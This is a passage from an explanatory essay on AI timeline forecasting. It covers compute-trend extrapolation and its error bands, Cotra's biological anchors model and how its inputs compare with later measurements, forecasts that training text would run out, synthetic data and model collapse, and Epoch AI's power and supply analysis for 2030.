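Budgets made a similar jump. Sevilla and colleagues cite outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft player AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. These rough figures suggest that the earliest project was the most expensive. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* estimates that the cost of large-scale systems grew only 1.6x a year after September 2015, compared with 3.1x a year for all systems since 2009.

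Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI had mixed two kinds of project. Ordinary training runs kept growing at their usual pace, while a few companies began flagship projects two to three orders of magnitude larger. A jump like this late in a short series makes the fitted growth rate higher. They are not confident in the division between the two groups, and they also consider a simpler explanation, that there was a single trend that slowed after 2017. Under either explanation, the 11.5x rate was temporary.

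### How wide the error band should be

A forecaster in 2018 could have put an error band around the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for one. They modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that every year it moves by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the effect of each shock is permanent. If s is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, then a forecast t years ahead based on m years of data has the following error:

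error variance = s² × (t + t²/m)

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made, and the second from error in the estimated growth rate, which recurs in every year of the forecast. The second term grows with the square of t, so a short record reduces accuracy most in long forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on the unit costs of 53 technologies, including chemicals, transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and beer. For each one, they made forecasts from past dates, using the five yearly changes before each date to forecast up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. A version of the formula that allows for such runs fitted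 well.

Suppose OpenAI had six years of data and wanted to forecast five years ahead, with an assumed s of 0.3 orders of magnitude. The variance is 0.09 × (5 + 25/6) = 0.825, whose square root is about 0.9 orders, so a typical error is a factor of eight in either direction. If the variance is twice as large, as in Farmer and Lafond's tests, the typical error becomes 1.3 orders, or a factor of 19. A forecaster who had to estimate s from the same six years would need an even wider band.

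An s of 0.3 may be too low. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster tend to be more volatile, and training compute was growing about three times as fast, in orders of magnitude per year, as the cost of DNA sequencing was falling. Yet 0.3 is slightly less than the 0.36 orders of magnitude for DNA sequencing, the most volatile technology in the set.

Under the simple formula with s at 0.3, the thousandfold miss still looks extreme. July 2025 was about seven and a half years after OpenAI's data ended, and over that span the formula gives a typical error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, while the miss was three. Doubling the variance raises the typical error to 1.7 orders, which makes the miss unusual but not astonishing.

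More data narrows the band. With sixteen years of data, about what now exists since 2010, the simple formula gives an error of plus or minus 0.77 orders of magnitude for a forecast five years ahead. If compute grows 4.4x a year, it could reach a given level about 14 months earlier or later than forecast.

All of these bands assume a constant underlying growth rate. If growth drops from 11.5x to 4.4x a year, the forecast's error grows by 0.42 orders of magnitude annually and reaches 2.1 orders after five years, more than twice the typical error in the example. Farmer and Lafond did not model such breaks separately, though their data included changes of trend and their measured errors reflect them. Their sample may also understate the risk for training compute, because the cost of a solar panel can keep falling without anyone spending more each year, while the largest training runs grow this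 fast only if somebody keeps raising the budget.

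## The biological anchors forecast of 2020 and what happened to its inputs

In 2018, OpenAI projected the growth of compute but did not say how much would be enough for AGI. Two years later Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated both the growth and the threshold. When she released her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that its numbers were still "very much in flux". The method became known as biological anchors because she based the threshold on the computation that brains and evolution have carried out.

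Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median estimate was about 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls her report the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s but says its date is no longer plausible.

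### Six ways to count a brain's training

Cotra treated the human brain as proof that a finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence. She then had to decide what counts as training a brain. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to her report, explains her six answers, all of which assume 2020 algorithms.

The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation one brain performs between birth and age 32. The first estimate was about 10^27 FLOP. Cotra thought this was too low because human inventions are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature, and because the figure implied a substantial chance that a project the size of AlphaStar would already have been transformative. She raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

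The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm and that 10^21 of them were alive at any time, together performing 10^25 FLOP a second. Over about a billion years, or roughly 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

Three more anchors ask what it would take to train a neural network that computes about as much as a brain. They use a unit called the subjective second, the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. They also need an effective horizon length, which is how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It is about one subjective second for predicting the next word, but could be far longer for a skill whose results take weeks to appear. The calculation is:

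training FLOP = data points × subjective seconds per data point × FLOP per subjective second

In the medium-horizon version, Cotra's median model needs about 22 trillion data points. The horizon is the length of each data point, and here it runs from a thousand to a million subjective seconds, with a logarithmic midpoint of about 32,000 seconds, or nine hours. Her median of 3×10^34 FLOP therefore implies about 4×10^16 FLOP per subjective second. The short horizon runs from one second to a thousand and the long horizon from a million to a billion, so each step up multiplies the compute required by roughly a thousand. Cotra considered horizon length the largest uncertainty in the report.

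The genome anchor also assumes brain-like processing power, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Each data point takes years of subjective time, as in evolution, where an animal's genes are tested over its whole life.

### From six thresholds to one curve

Cotra next projected how much compute developers could afford. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. One dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and she expected that amount to double every 2.5 years. She also assumed that better algorithms would reduce the compute required, at a different rate for each anchor and with a limit on the total reduction.

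The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight in the forecast. In the forecast's 2025, $1 billion buys 4×10^26 FLOP, at 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar. Five years of better algorithms have cut the training requirement from 3×10^34 to 5×10^33 FLOP, which is still 13 million times more than $1 billion buys. By 2040 the requirement has reached its floor of 3×10^31 FLOP, while a $180 billion training run supplies 5×10^30. Affordable compute meets the requirement in 2044, when a run costs about $430 billion, or 1% of US GDP.

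The last column of the table repeats this calculation for each anchor, starting from mid-2025.

| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight | Requirement halves every | Most that algorithms can save | Affordable compute reaches the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100x | 2028 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 15% | 3 years | 100x | 2036 |
| Genome | 3×10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000x | 2042 |
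| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000x | 2044 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 20% | 2 years | 10,000x | 2063 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000x | 2078 |

The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The medians come from Cotra's algorithm projections. Epoch AI's guide centres the short horizon on 10^32 and the long one on 10^37, which would change their dates to 2038 and 2055. The dates also assume that each trend continues at its full rate until it reaches its limit. Cotra expected trends to level off more gradually, so her own dates are somewhat later.

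Each anchor is a range of possible compute requirements around a median. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the weighted share of these requirements that fall below the compute affordable by then. By 2050 affordable compute has passed the medians of four anchors with a combined weight of 60%, but the total probability is only about 47% because the upper part of each range is still out of reach. The probability is 8% by 2030 and 78% by 2100. The median year is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the probabilities were too high for the early years, when unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could cause delays, and too low for the later years, when researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI.

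### The inputs six years later

Cotra's forecast of training compute was very good. She predicted a $1 billion budget and 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar for 2025, which gives 4×10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5×10^26 that year. Epoch AI put price-performance at 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2023, two years earlier than she predicted. If it then improved 1.49x a year, Grok 4 cost a little under $600 million, so her overestimate of the budget roughly cancelled her underestimate of how much compute a dollar would buy.

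| Input | Cotra's projection | Measured or estimated | Effect of the error on her date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, then 1.41x a year | About $0.6 billion in 2025; recent growth 3.5x a year | Too late, if the growth continues |
| FLOP per dollar | 5×10^17 in 2026, growing 1.32x a year | About 1.3×10^18 in 2026, growing 1.49x a year | Too late |
| Compute needed for the same ability | 3 to 8 times less in 2026 than in 2020 | About 700 times less, at 3x a year | Much too late |
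| Effective compute | About 2.6x a year | 10.7x to 12x a year | Much too late |

The budget forecast looked far too high at the time. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares it with forecasts from a 2022 tournament by superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost about $61 million.

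Nobody outside the labs can yet check how much the largest training run of 2026 cost. If costs have kept growing 3.5x a year, Cotra's assumption that spending would grow slowly after 2025 is becoming a serious error, but that assumption cannot explain why her forecast date already looked too late in 2025.

Algorithmic progress explains most of that. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much compute an image classifier needed to match AlexNet. The requirement fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and 3.5 years because researchers had optimised directly for such benchmarks but could not do the same for a transformative model that did not exist. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any of the other three.

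Astral Codex Ten puts Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress at 1.3x a year and the actual rate at 3x. It says her estimate was too low because AlexNet was an easy target for which researchers had already found most of the savings, and progress is faster on hard tasks at the frontier. The 3x figure is uncertain. If the study that found only a 7.5-fold shared gain at the frontier is right, Cotra's error was much smaller.

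In 2023, Tom Davidson built a successor to Cotra's model that added the speed-up that comes when AI does part of the research. His model moved the median from 2053 to 2043. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 analysis by John Crox, applied Epoch AI's measurements to Davidson's model. Effective compute grew about 12x a year by those measurements, while the model had assumed 2.5x. According to Astral Codex Ten, this change moves the median to 2030.

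Repeating the exercise on the medium-horizon anchor shows which corrections matter. The second column keeps Cotra's 1,000-fold ceiling on compute savings from better algorithms, and the third removes it. Both keep the spending limit of 1% of GDP.

| Inputs | With the ceiling | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2044 | 2042 |
| Measured spending and price-performance, Cotra's algorithms | 2038 | 2038 |
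| Cotra's spending and price-performance, algorithms at 3x a year | 2044 | 2032 |
| All measured rates | 2037 | 2030 |

Astral Codex Ten argues that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. For this anchor, that is true only if Cotra's ceiling on algorithmic savings is also removed. At 3x a year, algorithmic progress had by 2026 delivered nearly all the savings she allowed until 2100, so a faster rate changes nothing while the ceiling remains.

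The corrected model's 2030 date requires spending to keep growing 3.5x a year until one training run costs about $160 billion. If spending grows more slowly, the model gives a later date.

### Cotra's own revision

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She now gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% in her 2020 forecast) and 60% by 2050.

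Her main reason was that she now required less of the model. In 2020 she had imagined one that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most of the work of AI development would be enough. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, a model that made AI development ten times faster would cut that to one year. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them.

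The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had given weight to long horizons largely because she thought a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and training that ability could require many slow examples. A model might speed up software development without that ability, because there is a huge amount of code to train on and feedback is quick. She added an explicit anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one subjective second.

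She also decided that her 2020 figure for FLOP per dollar had been nearly ten times too low, but that correction probably went too far. Starting from the corrected figure of 10^18 in 2020, her growth rate gives 2.3×10^18 for 2023, almost six times Epoch AI's figure for that year. Her original projection for 2023 was too low by a factor of less than two.

Under the post, a reader asked whether Cotra still expected algorithmic efficiency to double only every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested it doubled every year. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had similar doubts. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he changed the inputs of Cotra's model and got a median AGI date of 2030 or earlier. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single numbers rather than ranges for the halving time of compute prices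 and the rate of algorithmic progress. A range for algorithmic progress would have raised the probability of early dates above 8%.

Cotra acknowledged pressures on her judgement. Large revisions would make her earlier work look less reasonable, which encouraged her to make small ones. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and almost all the criticism she heard was that her dates were too late.

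### Whether biology says anything about the date

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, criticised the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He also expected AGI to require new methods, which no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar forecast in 1988, when he used an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict that supercomputers would match it by about 2010.

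He concluded from this that Cotra's date was probably too late. If existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers had thirty years to find better ones.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky later that month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He had already defended the method in November, before Yudkowsky's attack, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. There he accepts most of the specific criticisms he had heard and defends the method for a more modest purpose, setting a rough latest date. If training a very large model with known methods would eventually work, that date is the year in which someone can afford to do it, and any better method would bring it forward. On this reading, AI that arrives in 2032 would not refute a forecast of 2050. However, a latest date is of little help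 to a planner who needs to know whether to expect AGI in five years or in twenty, and many readers used Cotra's median as a central estimate.

The thresholds also depend heavily on what is counted. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects proposed corrections to the evolution anchor's estimate of 10^41 FLOP, which omits the compute needed to simulate the environment in which animals evolved. Including it raises the estimate to 10^45 FLOP by one method and to 10^60 by another, which simulates the whole Earth molecule by molecule. These corrections hardly affect the median, because the evolution anchor has a weight of 10% and already lies beyond 2050.

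A more damaging exchange concerns how people use the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, recalled changing Cotra's parameters one by one to the values he thought right and getting a median of around 2030. A critic replied that a method that can produce 2030 as easily as 2050 must depend on intuition, with the parameters chosen to fit. Kokotajlo answered that working through the model had changed his intuitions, but agreed that they still played a central part. The critic has a point about the threshold, since nothing determines the choice between 10^31 and 10^38, but the objection is weaker for the other inputs, because measurements have since shown which values were wrong.

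If algorithms improve 3x a year, the lifetime anchor's median falls from 10^28 FLOP to about 4×10^25 by 2025, and Grok 4 used more than ten times that. Even if algorithmic gains are capped at 100-fold, as Cotra assumed, Grok 4 was well past the median. No industrial revolution has followed, so the lower half of the anchor's distribution looks wrong, as Cotra suspected when she gave the anchor only 5% weight. The larger anchors remain untested.

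Astral Codex Ten also rules out a horizon of seconds, because models can already do tasks that take people that long and have not transformed the world. However, Cotra's horizon measures how much data it takes to judge a change during training, not how long a finished model can work. Today's models learned largely by predicting the next word, with a horizon of about a second, and can complete tasks that take people hours. That suggests training horizons can be much shorter than the tasks a model can later complete, which favours Cotra's lower-compute anchors.

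Yudkowsky was right that the forecast date would move closer, but so far it has moved mainly because existing methods improved faster than Cotra assumed. The new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared.

### Thresholds without biology

In 2023 Epoch AI instead derived the threshold from a scaling law, using a method it called the Direct Approach. A language model's loss above the irreducible minimum measures how much its text differs from human text, on average per token (a word or piece of a word). As training compute grows, this difference shrinks, and a judge needs more text to tell the model from a human expert. If a judge cannot tell them apart after reading text as long as a scientific paper, the model can presumably do the thinking needed to write one.

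Epoch AI assumed that the model would have to imitate human text well enough that the judge needed between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens (an 80% interval) to spot it reliably. It also assumed that human judges need about 53 times as much text as an ideal one, which lowers the requirement. The scaling law then gives the compute required. Because labs may find a route that takes less compute than imitating human text so closely, Epoch AI treated the result as a soft upper bound and moved it towards the largest existing training run, about 10^25 FLOP. It multiplied the distance in orders of magnitude by 5/7, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP became 10^30.

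Combining this with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms gave a median arrival date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 57% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2084. Epoch AI said that these figures were not its considered view of when transformative AI would arrive.

The Direct Approach replaces a loose analogy with a measured relationship, but its threshold still depends on judgement. Epoch AI polled its own staff to set the length of text and the factor of 53, and it called the factor perhaps the most subjective number in the model. Text can also pass for a scientific paper without reporting a real discovery, since a researcher has to run experiments and notice when they fail.

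More recent forecasts use observed performance. The *AI Futures Model*, on which Kokotajlo works, estimates the compute needed for an automated coder from the time horizons of existing models. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports slightly earlier dates than the previous version. The automated coder threshold is easier to test than one based on the brain's computation, because forecasters can check every few months whether horizons are lengthening as expected. It also covers one profession rather than everything a brain does.

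### If no amount of compute is enough

All these methods assume that a sufficient amount exists. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, denies this for language models. He argues that a system trained to predict text, however large, does not learn how the physical world works well enough to reason and plan like a person. If he is right, the gap to the threshold in the timeline formula is infinite, and no growth rate would produce a date.

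Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab, makes a different objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She points out that the relation between compute and ability keeps changing, and that small recent models often outperform much larger older ones. Her examples do not imply that compute can never suffice. Forecasters would count them as algorithmic progress, which brings forecast dates forward. But she is right that nobody can be sure how fast the relation will change, and Cotra's largest error was in estimating that speed.

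Cotra allowed for LeCun's view. She assigned a 10% probability to a requirement above every anchor, which includes the case where no amount of compute is enough. In her original model, she gave an 80% chance that scaling up 2020 techniques to a large but not astronomical amount of compute would succeed. By 2022 she was modestly more confident of this, because deep learning had not stalled.

Results from 2026 suggest that these methods have not stalled. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that models can often complete very large software projects when the result is easy to check, and its author came to expect faster progress in 2026 than in 2025. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks can measure reliably. The time horizon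 of GPT-4, from 2023, was a few minutes.

This evidence against LeCun's claim is weaker than it may seem, because software that can be tested automatically gives a model clear, immediate feedback in training, and much of science, management and physical work does not. The methods have also changed. Astral Codex Ten describes a bend in the trend of time horizons around 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but argues that it is too small to count as a new paradigm. A follower of LeCun could disagree and say that pure scaling had failed. Progress on long tasks whose results are hard to check would be a better test.

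A forecaster can give LeCun's view a probability. If there were a 20% chance that no amount of compute would suffice, the Direct Approach's 57% chance by 2030 would fall to about 46%, and its median would move beyond 2030.

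## The forecasts that training text would run out

Neither OpenAI's trend line nor Cotra's model included a limit on training data. Such a limit began to look close in 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues showed that training text has to grow as fast as the number of parameters. The blogger nostalgebraist soon estimated that there was only enough good text to train a model 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla, which Hoffmann's team had trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Later that year, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026.

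### The 2022 forecast

The team had no direct measure of quality, so they counted the kinds of text that developers already preferred. They estimated that there were 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words in digitised books, 0.6 to 1 trillion in scientific papers and 0.3 to 4.2 trillion in public code. They assumed that these sources made up 30 to 50% of a good dataset, with the rest mostly filtered web pages. Scaling up from these sources gave a total of about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion, growing 4 to 5% a year. For language of any quality, including social media and recorded speech, they combined five methods to estimate 740 trillion words, with a range of 69 trillion to 71,000 trillion.

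The largest training set in October 2022 had 2 trillion words, and such sets had been doubling every 15.8 months, or growing 1.7x a year. A rough version of the forecast is:

years left = ln(stock ÷ current use) ÷ ln(yearly growth) = ln(9 ÷ 2) ÷ ln(1.7) = 2.8

By that estimate, high-quality text would run out in August 2025. Villalobos and colleagues ran a full simulation of this projection and got a median of mid-2024, with a 90% interval from mid-2023 to late 2025. Their second projection, in which the amount of text used for training grows with the square root of training compute, gave early 2024. Low-quality text would last until 2032 on the first projection and 2040 on the second.

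Developers reached the predicted limit when the team had expected, then went past it. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, which it had trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. That was more than the team's central estimate of all the high-quality text in existence. The team had forecast demand about right, but far more text was usable than it had counted.

### Why the date moved four years

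In June 2024, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published a new estimate under the old title, *Will we run out of data?* This time they started from the whole indexed web. They estimated its size from the number of results Google reported for words of known frequency, which gave a median of 250 billion pages, or roughly 500 trillion tokens. They judged 10 to 40% of this good enough to train on, then multiplied by two to five because a model can be trained on the same text more than once. This gave an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their median estimate of when the stock would run out moved to 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

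Two findings from 2023 lay behind the change. Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). From about 400 training runs they fitted a rule for how much fresh text a repeated dataset is worth:

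effective text = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r ÷ 15.4))]

Here U is the amount of unique text and r is the number of extra passes after the first. Four passes are about as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text. Further passes help less, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16.4 times the original text. Mixing in computer code stretched a limited supply of ordinary text by another factor of two.

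The central estimate of usable text rose about thirtyfold between the two versions, from 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. Datasets were by then growing 2.4x a year, and at that rate a thirtyfold increase would delay running out by only 3.9 years.

### Overtraining and the arithmetic since

The 2028 date assumes that developers train compute-optimally, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. Many instead overtrain, using more text and fewer parameters. For the same training compute, an overtrained model is slightly worse, but it is smaller and so costs less to run. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was trained on 214 tokens per parameter, about eleven times the optimal ratio.

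Training compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens, so at fixed compute, raising the ratio of tokens to parameters k-fold requires √k times as much text. Fivefold overtraining therefore needs 2.2 times the text, and hundredfold overtraining needs ten times. If compute grows 4x a year, the text requirement doubles each year, so text runs out 1.2 years earlier with fivefold overtraining and 3.3 years earlier with hundredfold. This agrees with the dates Villalobos and colleagues give, 2027 and 2025 respectively. They calculated that even hundredfold overtraining could maximise a developer's profit if demand responded strongly enough to price and quality.

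The same division can be done with a more recent training set, the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen3, released in April 2025. There are now three estimates of the growth rate: 2.4x in the 2024 forecast, 2.7x in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (commissioned by Google DeepMind), and 3.7x in Epoch AI's running list of datasets.

| Effective stock | At 2.4x a year | At 2.7x a year | At 3.7x a year |
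|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | June 2026 | May 2026 | February 2026 |
| 300 trillion tokens | September 2027 | June 2027 | December 2026 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | February 2029 | September 2028 | November 2027 |

### What developers train on now

Disclosed training sets have not grown at any of these rates. In Epoch AI's list, which runs to August 2025, Qwen3 is followed in size by Meta's Llama 4, at 30 trillion tokens. The list gives a much larger figure, 150 trillion, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI said only "trillions". That figure is probably an inference, because it is close to the model's estimated training compute divided by the operations needed per token. Some of that compute may have gone into later stages of training.

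In early 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which it made by training the earlier Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, according to the technical report quoted in Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*. K2 had already been trained on 16 trillion, so the total was about 31 trillion. If the largest training sets had grown 2.4x a year after Qwen3, they would have held about 70 trillion tokens by then. Moonshot is weak evidence about the frontier, because its president says it could not afford to simply scale up compute, and the leading American labs publish no token counts for their best models. Still, the largest published token counts appear not to have grown since spring 2025.

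Much of the growth now comes from data that models write themselves. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, people supply the problems and the tests. A model attempts each problem many times, a program tests each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model, needed tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and generated trillions of tokens from them, or about a hundred thousand for every human-made token. Models can also produce text in sufficient volume. OpenAI's models were already producing around 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, enough to match the size of Qwen3's training set in a year.

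Developers also train on data generated by other companies' models. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early data for the later stages of training its Inkling model.

Labs now pay for tasks, tests and expert judgement, which have become the scarce goods. A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping site, in which a program can score what the model does. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Surge AI, which hires people to write and grade training data, took in more than $1 billion in 2024, according to Reuters. Although these sums are large for data, the labs spend far more on compute.

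Villalobos and colleagues suggested that if data became the bottleneck, labs would start to spend more on data than on compute. Labs have not done so, but this test has become harder to interpret because a lab that generates its own data pays for it out of the compute budget.

### Model collapse

The best-known argument against synthetic data is that training models on model output makes them worse. In *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real text, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, rose from about 20 to 28. They called this decline model collapse. When they kept 10% of the original data in each round, the decline was minor.

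According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), models collapse mainly because each round of training loses some information about the real data. Rare things are lost first. For example, a phrase that appears once in a million sentences has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a million, and a model that learns only from a sample without the phrase cannot recover it.

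Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that new text is added to the old internet rather than replacing it. They trained small models on short children's stories. Error kept rising when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stopped rising when the output was added to that data. A simple regression model shows why. If the data is replaced, every round adds the same amount of error, so the error after n rounds is n times as large as after one. If the data accumulates, the nth batch is only 1/n of the pool and adds 1/n² as much error as the first, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65.

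Synthetic data can make a model worse even when its error stays bounded. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that Kazdan and colleagues found that accumulating synthetic data gave a poorer final model than training on real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) points to a "robust negative result" by Dohmatob and colleagues, in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. Dohmatob's team uses a stricter definition, under which a model has collapsed if more data stops improving it, and found that this could happen with 1% synthetic data. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser's team showed that quality need not keep falling, but synthetic text may still be a poor way to sustain a scaling law.

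These experiments don't bear very directly on what the labs do, because each new model learns from unselected output. A lab that keeps only the programs that pass their tests adds information the model did not have, namely which of its attempts were right. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left the study of filtered data for later work.

A better objection to training on a model's own filtered output is that a test can only pick out solutions the model sometimes produces. Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem and found that the versions before reinforcement learning solved as many problems as the versions after it, or more. Training had made correct answers more frequent without adding new ones. But the study used fairly small models and short training, and the time horizons measured since then are hard to reconcile with a low limit on what this training can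 achieve. It is still unclear how far the gains carry over to work that no program can check.

### Why neither line predicted progress

The 2022 exhaustion date passed without a visible slowdown. Reading it as the date AI would stall would have been a mistake, even though the demand forecast behind it held up well. The team had warned of this, listing synthetic data and better filtering of low-quality text among its caveats, and both followed. The opposite mistake was to extrapolate token counts in a straight line and treat them as a measure of progress. The disclosed counts flattened in 2025, but time horizons kept lengthening the following year.

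A limit on one kind of data changed which data developers used. Scarcity made the substitutes worth paying for, as Villalobos and colleagues expected in 2024. Their newer forecast cannot be scored yet, because its range runs to 2032 and Qwen3's training set was only 12% of their central estimate of the stock of public text. It may never be scored cleanly, because labs now have less reason to use up the public web.

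### Where data could still bind

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) argues that data will limit training in the long run because web text grows roughly linearly while compute grows exponentially. It lists languages other than English, high-quality code, mathematics and medicine as areas where the shortage is already acute. Generated data can most easily fill the gap in code and mathematics, because a program can check the result. Medicine is much harder, and so is any work whose outcome takes months to appear. In biology the data may not exist until someone runs the experiment. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from structures that laboratories had measured, and generated text could not have replaced those measurements.

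Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding private messages and closed social media would triple the raw stock of text to about 3,000 trillion tokens but delay its exhaustion by only a year and a half. Using them would also be a grave breach of privacy. Epoch AI estimates that images and video could increase the stock at least tenfold, provided that training on them improves the abilities people pay for.

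Synthetic data also lets labs make up for a shortage of text by using more compute. Generating a token takes about a third of the compute of training on one. If a lab keeps one attempt in ten, each useful token takes 4.3 times as much compute as a token of web text. For a lab whose compute grows 4x a year, using only such data would cause a one-time delay of about a year. Reinforcement learning wastes less compute because models also learn from failed attempts.

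If none of the substitutes worked well enough, developers could still train larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with the stock fixed at 300 trillion tokens, this would produce gains equivalent to up to two orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling, but would require two to three orders of magnitude more compute. Progress would continue for three to six years, slowing each year, and then level off.

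## Epoch AI's study of growth to 2030, checked against supply in 2026

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) examined four possible limits on the largest training run: power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (the unavoidable delays inside a computation). Training compute was then growing about 4x a year. Epoch AI judged that supply would probably let this growth continue through 2030, making a run of 2×10^29 FLOP feasible by then. The increase in compute over GPT-4 would be as large as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI expected power to become the tightest limit, followed by chips.

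The study forecast only what would be feasible. The hardware for such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI left open whether anyone would pay.

The largest training runs at first grew faster than Epoch AI projected. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8×10^25 FLOP in mid-2024. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 4.1x a year, the largest run in mid-2025 would have used 1.6×10^26 FLOP, but Grok 4 used about three times that. From Grok 4's level, growth of 3.3x a year would be enough to reach 2×10^29 FLOP by mid-2030.

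### From gigawatts to FLOP

An H100 chip draws 700 watts. Supporting hardware such as processors and network equipment roughly doubles that, and cooling and power distribution add another fifth to the total, so a data centre needs about 1,700 watts of capacity per chip. Meta used 16,000 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, which comes to 27 megawatts (MW).

A run of 2×10^29 FLOP needs 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected the power requirement to grow much less. Chips would become four times as energy-efficient by 2030. Labs would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which takes half the energy, and training runs would last three times as long. The requirement is then:

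power = 27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 MW

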